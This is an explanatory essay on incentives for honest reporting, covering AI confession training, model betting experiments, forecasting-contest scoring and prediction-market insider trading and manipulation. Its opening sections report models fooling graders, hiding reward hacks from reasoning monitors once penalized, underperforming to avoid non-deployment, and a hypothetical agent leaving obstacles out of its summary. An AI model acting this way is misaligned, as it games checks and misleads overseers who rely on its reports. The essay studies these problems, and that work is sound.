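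A model rewarded for honest confessions could try to fool the judge that scores them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly will usually be the easier way to earn that reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. Falsely denying the fake might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. But a model that admits the fake can point to exactly what it did, which is easy to verify. Admitting it therefore earns more on average if the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

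OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge more often as training continued. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until they reported nearly every case in which the model had missed the word counts.

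OpenAI's main result is that the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That figure counts cases where the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour. When it did misbehave, it confessed about 74% of the time, according to OpenAI's research paper on the method. If the two averages can be combined directly, the model would misbehave in about 170 of 1,000 cases, confessing in 126 and not confessing in 44. A model that misbehaved in only 44 cases and never confessed would have the same 4.4% rate.

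OpenAI attributes most of the missed cases to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model didn't detect. That is plausible given how badly models evaluate their finished work, but it means confessions are least useful for errors the model doesn't detect.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is a gain in honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions to bad behaviour before and after training. The largest change was that the model more often said outright that it had broken an instruction and less often said it was unsure. So training may mainly have made vague confessions more definite.

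On one test, the confession rate appeared to fall after training. The test gives a model a reason to underperform by telling it that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the cases counted as missed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but a safety tester would most want to know the motive. The researchers also warn that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about and leave out those nobody thought to ask about.

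### What happens when admitting a fault is costly

The hard programming task also shows what could go wrong if a developer penalized admissions. Suppose success earns 1 point, and a grader subtracts c points whenever the model reports that it used a shortcut. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.1, while a shortcut earns 0.5 − c if the model reports it and 0.5 if it doesn't. Raising c lowers the score for reported shortcuts, but an unreported shortcut still earns more than an honest attempt. The penalty would deter shortcuts only if the grader could also detect unreported ones.

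In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a model became less likely to mention its shortcuts in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Developers often monitor this text for signs of cheating, but in this run a penalty for shortcuts had reached it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

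A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause, although the evidence comes from only two runs. The effect on ordinary reports could also be different, because written reasoning isn't addressed to a user.

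A model may also leave problems out of its reports even if nobody has penalized it for admitting them. Suppose a coding agent can't find a file it needs, works around the gap and doesn't mention this in its summary. It may have learned to do this from a grader that preferred complete-looking answers, or it may have a general habit of writing short summaries. A developer would have to train the same model with different graders to tell which explanation is right. If the agent mentions the missing file when told to list any obstacles, it could probably have reported the problem the first time.

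OpenAI's confession experiments show that a model can learn to admit faults when admissions aren't penalized. They don't show whether penalties would teach it to stay silent, because the control model had no confession output. Google's two runs are the only direct comparison here, but they agree with the simple calculation. A developer who rewarded confessions and then used them to penalize the confessed behaviour would bring back the incentive to stay silent.

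### Can the size of a bet reveal what a model believes?

If a model's stated probability is inflated, the amount it bets might be a better guide to whether it is right. In Todasco's experiment, models bet invented coins on other models' answers, and nearly all the largest bets were right. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with bets than without, but if betting made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time (p = .089).

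The design has a flaw, however, because every bet was at even odds. A bettor who stakes s coins on a prediction with probability p wins s with probability p and loses s otherwise, so her expected gain is

ps − (1−p)s = s(2p−1).

A bettor who thinks a win is more likely than a loss expects to gain more by staking more. The models could stake up to 100,000 coins, and the instructions told them to maximize their final balance. At that limit, a bettor who believes the chance of winning is 55% expects to gain 10,000 coins, and one who believes it is 95% expects to gain 90,000. Both should stake the full 100,000, so the stake doesn't show how confident each bettor is.

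A second rule complicates this slightly because it capped the total bets in each round at the coins in hand. In the first round, the models had 1,000,000 coins to spread over 150 predictions. A bettor who wanted the most coins on average would bet the single-bet limit on each of her ten or so safest predictions and one coin on each of the others. Her stakes would show which ten she ranked highest, but not whether she thought they were 70% or 99% likely.

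The models did not bet like this. Across the nine betting runs, they had enough coins to place about 850 bets at the limit over four rounds, but they placed only 170 that reached even 40,000 coins and spread the rest of their money over smaller bets. Their stakes therefore carried information about their confidence, but a reader would need to know a model's attitude to risk to turn them into probabilities. For example, a gambler who wants her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run follows the Kelly criterion, which tells her to stake a fraction 2p−1 of it on an even-odds bet, where p is her probability of winning. At 60%, she stakes a fifth of her money. A more cautious gambler who always stakes half as much as the criterion recommends would stake a fifth of her money at 70%.

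The predictions were also fairly easy. Four of the six models that answered the questions got 94% right, and the other two got 30%. Someone who always bet on the four and against the two would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the betting models were overall, with or without coins. With coins, accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, probably because the results of each round showed which models were weak. Without coins, it rose only from 79% to 82%, although the models saw the same results. But the instructions also differed in other ways, describing the model as an "expert gambler" in one condition and a "careful forecaster" in the other, so the coins may not explain the faster learning.

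Todasco suggests that a future experiment ask for probabilities and score them with the Brier or logarithmic rule. A model would then get the best expected score only by reporting p itself. It would still need an incentive to maximize its score, and merely mentioning a penalty in the instructions has had little effect in other experiments.

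## Can forecasters game a scored competition?

Forecasters can game a scored competition if prizes go only to the top places. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But to win a prize they need to outscore other contestants, and honest forecasts may not be the best way to do that.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters compete on one question, and the better score wins. One believes the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she exaggerates and says 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18.

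### Many questions, one event

Adding questions normally reduces the role of luck, but not if the answers all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected many political and economic questions about 2025.

Suppose a contest has 20 questions whose answers all depend on one event with a 50% chance of happening. A calibrated forecaster says 50% every time and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler puts 90% on every answer that would follow from the event. She scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Her average of 0.41 is much worse, but she beats the calibrated forecaster half the time.

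Gambling doesn't improve her chances against a single calibrated rival, because if both said 50% they would tie, and a coin toss to break the tie would also give her one chance in two. Against nine such rivals, gambling raises her chance of winning from one in ten to one in two. If one of the nine gambles the other way, one of the two gamblers is certain to win.

A benchmark that compares many AI forecasters may therefore rank an overconfident one first, even if no developer intended to gamble. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems make such bets, because language models' forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent.

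They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single event decides the result. Over five periods, each with its own 50/50 event, the gambler has to guess at least four correctly to beat the calibrated forecaster, and her chance of winning falls to 19%. But if she says 60% instead of 90%, three correct guesses are enough, so she wins half the time with an expected score of only 0.26.

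Some winners have said that they chose their forecasts strategically. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

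Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much such tactics help. In a contest with five questions and 30 other entrants, a forecaster who knew the true odds finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she reported them honestly, and 17.3% if she distorted two of her answers. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the forecasters most likely to reach the top five were skilled ones who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly did worse than a group of unskilled ones.

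### Towards the consensus or away from it

Forecasters who want a reputation for being well informed may distort their forecasts in the opposite direction. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses both motives in one model.

Suppose the consensus is that the best AI model will score 60% on some benchmark in December, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 80%. If the consensus and her evidence are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 70%.

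Her clients assume that she is honest, so if she says 70%, they can work out that her evidence pointed to 80%. In December they will judge her by how close that evidence came to the real score. She expects a score of about 70%, so she wants them to think that her evidence pointed to 70%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would say 65%. To look well informed, she therefore says 65%, which is closer to the consensus than the 70% she expects.

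This works only as long as the clients believe she is reporting her true estimate. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that once clients understand her motive, she can no longer convey her exact evidence. As with cheap talk, she can still convey something coarser, such as "above the consensus" or "below it". Her forecasts are then less precise, but no longer biased towards the consensus. The clients can avoid the problem by committing to judge her only by the size of her error, because then her best forecast is 70%.

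Now suppose she enters a contest with a very large number of similar forecasters, and those closest to the real score share the prize. Most of the others will be nearer to 60% than she is, so if the score is high, she will share the prize with fewer people. Her expected winnings are proportional to

(chance that her forecast is right) / (number of entrants who would be right with her).

If she moves slightly above 70%, the top of this fraction hardly changes, because 70% is the peak of her own estimate, but the bottom falls noticeably. When everyone reasons this way, each forecaster gives her own evidence a weight of

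[√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν

where τ is the precision of her evidence and ν is the precision of the consensus. If the two are equal, the weight is 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, and she says 72.4%. The winner of the 2022 contest described almost the same calculation, dividing the probability of being accurate by the density of competitors with similar predictions.

Data on professional forecasters fit the contest theory better. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tended to turn out too high. But this doesn't prove that the forecasters were competing for first place. Skilled forecasters' numbers stray further from the consensus, so someone who knows she is skilled may also exaggerate to show it. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on reputation by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.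 The standard theory predicts this, since forecasters have less reason to move towards a weak consensus, but it doesn't predict two other effects found in the experiment.

### When the leader plays safe

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that asking many questions doesn't always make contestants honest, contrary to a common assumption. In its example, one expert knows the true chance of every event, while her rivals know nothing and believe each event has a 50% chance. Her advantage is so large that she can lose only through bad luck, and she can reduce that risk by moving her forecasts towards theirs.

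Suppose the expert faces ten independent questions and knows that one answer to each has an 80% chance of being right. If she says 80% every time, she beats a rival who always says 50% as long as at least seven of the likelier answers come true, and the chance of that is 88%. If she says 65% instead, she needs only six, which raises her chance of winning to 97% but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

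With hundreds of questions, the expert would almost certainly win whether or not she hedged, so hedging would gain her very little. But honesty still wouldn't be her best strategy if she cared only about winning.

Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be nearly honest if they are close in skill and unsure enough about each other's forecasts. They expect more distortion when there are several good forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others. They conjecture that the most accurate forecaster usually wins if there are enough questions. If they are right, a contest with many questions can identify a good forecaster even though the probabilities it collects are distorted. They suggest reducing the distortion by showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who don't know whether they are ahead or behind can't tell whether to hedge or gamble.

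### Faults in real scoring systems

Sempere and Lawsen also found faults that affect forecasters who aren't trying to finish first. They examined Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a research centre at Georgetown University.

Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged the Brier score over the days a question was open, which made the rule improper if a question could close early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore has an expected loss of

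0.1(1−p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest when p is 74%, even though she believes 10%. The solution is to give those two weeks a weight of 2/52 in both cases, and then her best report is 10%. Metaculus already did this, although new users were often surprised that questions that resolved early earned them so few points.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its in-house platform used a proper rule. It had pointed out the problem during the US government tournament in which it first competed, but other participants voted not to fix it. The flaw matters beyond the public site because Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open. Sempere and Lawsen think the flaw probably has little effect on Good Judgment's published findings.

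Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd doesn't stop them from choosing questions strategically. Suppose the crowd says 5%, and a forecaster knows the event won't happen. She beats the crowd by only 0.0025 if she says 0%. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so a good forecaster would lower her average by answering this question.

If a platform adds up these relative scores instead of averaging them, forecasters have a reason to copy the crowd on every question. Suppose two people say 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average, 60%. If the event happens, the first two have an average loss of 0.20 and the copier has a loss of 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the losses are 0.40 and 0.36. Either way, the copier does 0.04 better than their average without knowing anything about the question. In 2021, at least one of the top ten forecasters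 on Metaculus's leaderboard had done worse per question than the site's crowd forecast.

Contestants also have a reason to keep useful information to themselves. In the Metaculus tournament on AI progress, participation in the first round was so low that the organisers began requiring each participant to publish at least three comments. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. Paying a group for its joint accuracy would give its members a reason to share with each other.

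In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with two scores. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, which adjusts for difficulty. The baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. Metaculus intends it for people who like to forecast every question, so it still rewards volume. Forecasters can also still gain by copying the crowd forecast, because it earns a positive peer score, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

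According to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, Metaculus also redesigned its tournament prizes to balance rewards for top forecasters against wider participation. Spreading the prize money makes gambling less attractive, but a forecaster still has some reason to gamble unless each extra point in her score earns her the same amount.

### Arriving late

A forecaster can also improve her score by waiting. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and the event happens. One forecaster says 70% throughout. Another joins after 90 days, when the news has made the outcome clearer, and says 95%. Their Brier scores depend on which days count:

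| Days counted | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last day | 0.09 | 0.0025 | Late |
| Each forecaster's own active days | 0.09 | 0.0025 | Late |
| All 100 days, with 50% for missing days | 0.09 | 0.225 | Early |
| All 100 days, with a crowd forecast of 60% for missing days | 0.09 | 0.144 | Early |
| The ten days they share | 0.09 | 0.0025 | Late |

The late forecaster deserves to win on the shared days, because the early one could have read the same news and didn't change her forecast. If she had also moved to 95% after 90 days, the two would have tied on the shared days. But averaging each forecaster's score over their own active days would still have put her behind, at 0.081 against 0.0025, just because she had also forecast when the question was harder.

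Comparing only shared days removes this penalty but gives the early forecaster no credit for the 90 days before the late forecaster started. Averaging over all 100 days gives her credit, but the result depends on how the platform fills in the late forecaster's missing days. Sempere and Lawsen suggest using the crowd's forecast. If the crowd had said 75% instead of 60%, the late forecaster would have scored 0.057 and won.

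Metaculus tried to discourage late entry with its *New scoring system* (2016), which rewarded forecasters for being right for as long as possible. Metaculus acknowledged the drawback that a last-minute prediction now had very little effect. Someone who learned something important on the last day would gain little by reporting it.

Metaculus now also offers a spot score, which counts only the forecast in place at one set moment, normally when the site reveals the crowd's forecast (Metaculus FAQ). Forecasters gain nothing by waiting past that moment, and they can't copy a crowd forecast they haven't seen. But they also have no reason to update afterwards, so to get current probabilities, a site has to score later forecasts too.

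### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. A contestant either wins or loses, so small changes to her forecast often make no difference. Their solution is to choose the winner by a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. On a single question with n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

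1/n + (1/n)(Sᵢ − average S of the other forecasters)

where S is 1 minus the Brier loss, so higher is better. The probabilities always add up to 1. With two forecasters, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

In the earlier example, the forecaster believed 80% and her rival said 90%. Under the lottery, her chances are:

| Her report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance, by her own belief |
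|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating raised her chance of winning from 20% to 80% in the ordinary contest, but here it lowers her chance slightly. Her report affects only S₁, so she is most likely to win when her expected Brier score is best, which requires reporting her true probability.

For a contest with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and whoever has the most points wins the prize. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

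This version doesn't prevent gambling if the questions all depend on one event. A gambler who guesses the event correctly has better odds in every lottery, so with enough questions she will almost certainly finish with the most points. The organisers can instead average each forecaster's chances over all the questions and hold a single lottery. Honesty is then the best strategy even when questions are related, but with n forecasters, even a perfect one's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100.

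The lottery is also less reliable than an ordinary contest at picking the best forecaster when there are few independent questions. Suppose the expert knows that one answer to each of ten questions has an 80% chance of being correct, while her rival always says 50%. If both are honest, she wins an ordinary contest 88% of the time. With lotteries, she has a 54.5% chance of winning each point and a 61% chance of winning the contest. She would need about 170 questions to reach 88%.

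This problem gets worse with more entrants. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters grows like n log n with these lotteries, but only like log n in an ordinary contest with honest entrants. With 100 entrants, that could mean roughly a hundred times as many questions. The comparison favors the ordinary contest, because it assumes entrants are honest when they have reasons not to be. A later design instead adds random noise to the choice of winner. It needs about log n questions, but makes forecasters only approximately honest.

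Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and they think one reason is that organisers don't want to pick winners at random. Their own proposal, WOMAC, avoids a lottery by scoring each forecaster against the combination of the other forecasters' predictions that best fits the outcomes. Someone who gives 6% to an event with a true chance of 5% therefore doesn't get a terrible score if it happens. On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scoring did. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that it makes honesty the best strategy, and someone who was right when everyone else was wrong could get a poor score.

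Even a lottery controls only who gets the organisers' prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster still has a reason to gamble if the reputation she gains from a high rank is worth more to her than the prize money, especially if she can enter many contests and publicise only her best results. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, although organisers might then have to offer larger prizes to attract entrants.

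## Does betting money make predictions more honest?

Betting makes exaggeration expensive, but only for people who bet, and only up to their stake. Large-scale betting on predictions is usually arranged through a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. A market also avoids the top-heavy prizes that tempt contestants to distort their forecasts, because a trader expects to profit from every underpriced contract she buys, even if someone else earns more.

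### What a market price means

The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on OpenAI releasing a new model by March costs $0.50, a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 10 cents on each one she buys. If she thought the chance was 40%, she could buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no release. Purchases push the price towards the buyers' beliefs until nobody wants to trade.

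Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when the price equals the traders' average belief. In their simplest model, traders follow the Kelly criterion from the last section but one. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q, and sees a price of π, wants to buy

y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Suppose one trader has $1,000 and believes 70%, and another has $3,000 and believes 50%. At a price of $0.55, the first wants to buy 606 contracts and the second wants to sell 606, so the market settles there. That is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. The weighting helps if traders got rich by forecasting well, and not if they inherited the money.

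With other attitudes to risk, the price usually stays within about a percentage point of the average belief, as long as traders don't disagree too widely. The exception is a market where traders stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. If they are equally rich, a price of $0.33 means that two thirds of them think the chance is below 33%, and the average belief could be far from 33%.

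Prices near zero are also hard to interpret. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found that, in a sample of Polymarket markets, buyers of contracts under 10 cents typically paid 13 to 18% more than the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. A trader who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 5.5 cents therefore has no reason to buy it and correct the price.

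### The case for betting

Economists have long argued that markets forecast well because traders must "put their money where their mouth is". Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, trace that phrase to a 1999 paper by Robin Hanson, a pioneer of these markets. In 2012, the economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". A pundit who says she is 95% sure of something should be glad to risk $90 to win $10, because she expects to gain $5. If she really thinks the chance is 60%, she expects to lose $30.

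A bet also forces people to agree on terms. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 that within three years an AI image generator could draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly in every detail, with ten tries at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. They named Gwern Branwen as judge in case they disagreed. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Readers disputed the images, a team of professional data labellers sided with the readers, and Alexander agreed to wait for the deadline. In 2025 Branwen ruled that Alexander had won.

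Without written terms, Alexander might have kept counting the prediction as a success from September 2022. But the $100 probably mattered much less than the terms, the judge and the audience. Two people could have agreed on all of those without staking money.

A list of bets won is also a selective record, and a bettor can choose opponents whose predictions are worse than hers. An even-odds bet shows only that each side thinks it is more likely than not to win. Refusing a bet is weak evidence of insincerity, since people also refuse because they dislike gambling or can't afford to lose.

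### Does real money make markets more accurate?

The best-known study of this question began as a bet. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet on his view that real money makes markets more accurate. Servan-Schreiber recalls in Jewish World Review that Wolfers staked a bottle of Californian wine against a French one.

They and two colleagues compared NewsFutures, a play-money market, with TradeSports, a real-money betting exchange, on 208 American football games in 2003. They used the last price before noon on the day of each game. Both markets had a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. They also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th.

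The published margins of error overstate the uncertainty in this result because they were calculated as if the two sets of forecasts were independent. Both markets forecast the same games, and their prices differed by only 3.4 points on average. A gap of 0.01 in the Brier score between the markets would very likely have shown up.

But NewsFutures did offer incentives, since its richest players could bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Football fans also have plenty of public information and, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note, little reason to misreport their views. The study therefore shows that people who already care about a subject can forecast it well without risking money, but it doesn't test whether risking money deters people who want to mislead.

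*Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real money improved accuracy outside sport. According to *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano), Rosenbloom and Notz found an advantage in predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and on a small mixed set of events that included politics, tennis and golf, but none in baseball, basketball or hockey. One explanation they offered is that traders in both real-money and play-money markets can copy the odds bookmakers publish on team sports. On other subjects, well-informed people may go where they can profit.

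Gruca and colleagues compared play-money and real-money forecasts of the box-office takings of 19 films and found no significant difference in accuracy. The errors they list for each film average about 31% for the play-money forecasts and about 41% for the real-money ones. However, in roughly half of the real-money markets, all the traders were students using $5 or $10 that the organisers had given them, so they had little to lose. The study also found that the play-money market didn't become significantly more accurate over four years and more than 500 films, which casts doubt on the idea that play money has an advantage because good forecasters gradually accumulate most of it.

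More recent comparisons haven't settled the matter. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, reports that it is about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest real-money markets, but it made the comparison itself. Small stakes may also be enough. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study of the 2024 US elections in which PredictIt, a site that limited each position to $850, predicted the right outcome in 93% of its markets. That figure doesn't account for how easy the questions were.

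Play-money traders can also share a bias. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that they overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, but did not settle whether real stakes would change this. If the same bias applies to companies, markets on whether an AI developer will meet its own targets may be too optimistic.

These studies suggest that betting money adds little when good information is freely available, and may add more when someone has to be paid to reveal it. The release date of an AI model is an example of the second case, because most of the people who know it work for the developer.

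### Insiders at AI companies

In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, which are pseudonymous Polymarket accounts. The bets went back to March 2023 and concerned events such as the release of GPT-5. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again.

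In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. These bets look suspicious, but a proper test would also count the new wallets that bet on the wrong outcome, which people rarely investigate. Similar bets preceded other releases. The Information reported that four accounts together made over $13,000 when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, two days before the deadline they had bet on.

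Some people think markets should welcome such trades. Hanson told *Fortune* that "you want them trading", because a market's purpose is to inform decisions (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. They are right that such trades improve the price. If employees who know a launch date buy until the implied chance of a launch rises from 17% to 80%, everyone who relies on the price is better informed.

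How much this helps the public depends on how early it happens. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir describe an account that first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. A price that becomes accurate an hour before an AI launch is of little use to a business choosing a model or a government preparing for the launch.

An insider's profits are a misleading track record. An insider who pays 17 cents for a contract that pays $1 gets back almost six times her money, but she may have no idea what will happen in markets unrelated to her job. Anyone who ranks traders by profit will put her above a skilled forecaster who makes a few per cent on each trade.

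Other traders may then copy her and appear skilled too. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found large traders following suspected insiders into bets on military action. The suspected insiders earned 132% on average, while the large traders as a group lost 2%, so copying did not guarantee a profit.

An insider may also be able to influence the outcome, so a prediction might come true because somebody bet on it. An engineer who has bet on a launch by Friday has a reason to oppose a delay, even if a red-teamer has just found a problem. The red-teamer would have the same conflict of interest if she had made the same bet. An employee who bets against a launch has a reason to cause a delay.

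By August 2026, exchanges and authorities had begun to act against insider trading. Kalshi, which verifies its users' identities, bans it. The company told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that it had opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first quarter of 2026. Hong reports that Kalshi also referred trades by a former congressman, George Santos, to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these markets. In May, prosecutors charged a Google employee with making over $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information to bet on what people were searching for on Google. According to The Information, more companies are extending their rules on share trading to cover prediction markets.

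It is hard to tell how well this works. The number of investigations reflects how hard Kalshi is looking but doesn't measure how many insiders it misses. An employee can also ask a friend to place the bet.

### Moving the price

Insiders usually move a price towards the truth, but a manipulator moves it wherever she wants people to believe it should be. This can be cheap in a small market. Many markets on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money, have an automated dealer that holds "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price of "yes" at

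no shares / (yes shares + no shares).

The dealer's "yes" shares multiplied by its "no" shares must equal the same number after each trade as before. If the dealer starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A manipulator who spends 105.5 units of currency gets 201 "yes" shares and moves the price to 55%. If the true chance is 50%, her shares are worth 100.5 units, so she expects to lose only 5. Moving the price from 50% to 90% would take 2,000 units, and she would expect to lose 667 of them.

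When someone manipulates a prediction market's price, other traders can profit by pushing it back. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter rewarded some traders for high prices, but the others allowed for this and the prices stayed as accurate as before. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can improve accuracy, because the money a manipulator is willing to lose gives other traders a reason to become well informed. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports laboratory evidence that determined manipulators with enough money can mislead people who rely on the price.

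Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether they could manipulate prices on 817 Manifold markets. They chose at random whether to push each price up by 5 points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, or when another site had a market on the same question. Results were broadly similar in a follow-up on markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars, so using real money didn't prevent manipulation.

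Many questions about AI attract few traders, and a company could make its next model look more promising with a push of this size. Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody is manipulating the market. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people who suspected manipulation relied less on accurate prices and made worse decisions.

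### Fake trading volume

Traders can inflate the amount of money that changes hands in a market by wash trading, which means buying and selling among accounts that work together so that nobody's overall position changes. This can mislead people, who often use that amount to judge how seriously to take a price.

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading in Polymarket's complete trading history up to October 2025. They first scored each wallet by how consistently it closed its positions before the outcome was known. Honest traders do this too, so the researchers then repeatedly adjusted each wallet's score based on the scores of the wallets it traded with. This adjustment helps to identify wash traders because they trade mostly with one another.

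By this method, nearly 25% of all trading looked like wash trading. The share reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% that October. Sports markets had a share of 45%, and election markets had 17%. One likely motive was to earn a new cryptocurrency that traders expected Polymarket to give to its most active users. Trading was also free, and users didn't have to prove their identity.

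Dubach's estimate was much lower, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 22% across 600 markets in early 2026. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dubach counted only the most direct form of fake trading, in which a wallet trades with itself, and calls the figure a lower bound. A median across markets can also be low when a few big markets contain most of the fake trading. Neither method can prove that a particular trade was fake.

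Fake volume doesn't necessarily distort the price, but it makes the price seem to reflect the views of more people than it does. Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Wash trading could also draw attention to a market, because Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their trading volume over the previous 24 hours.

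### Distant events and catastrophes

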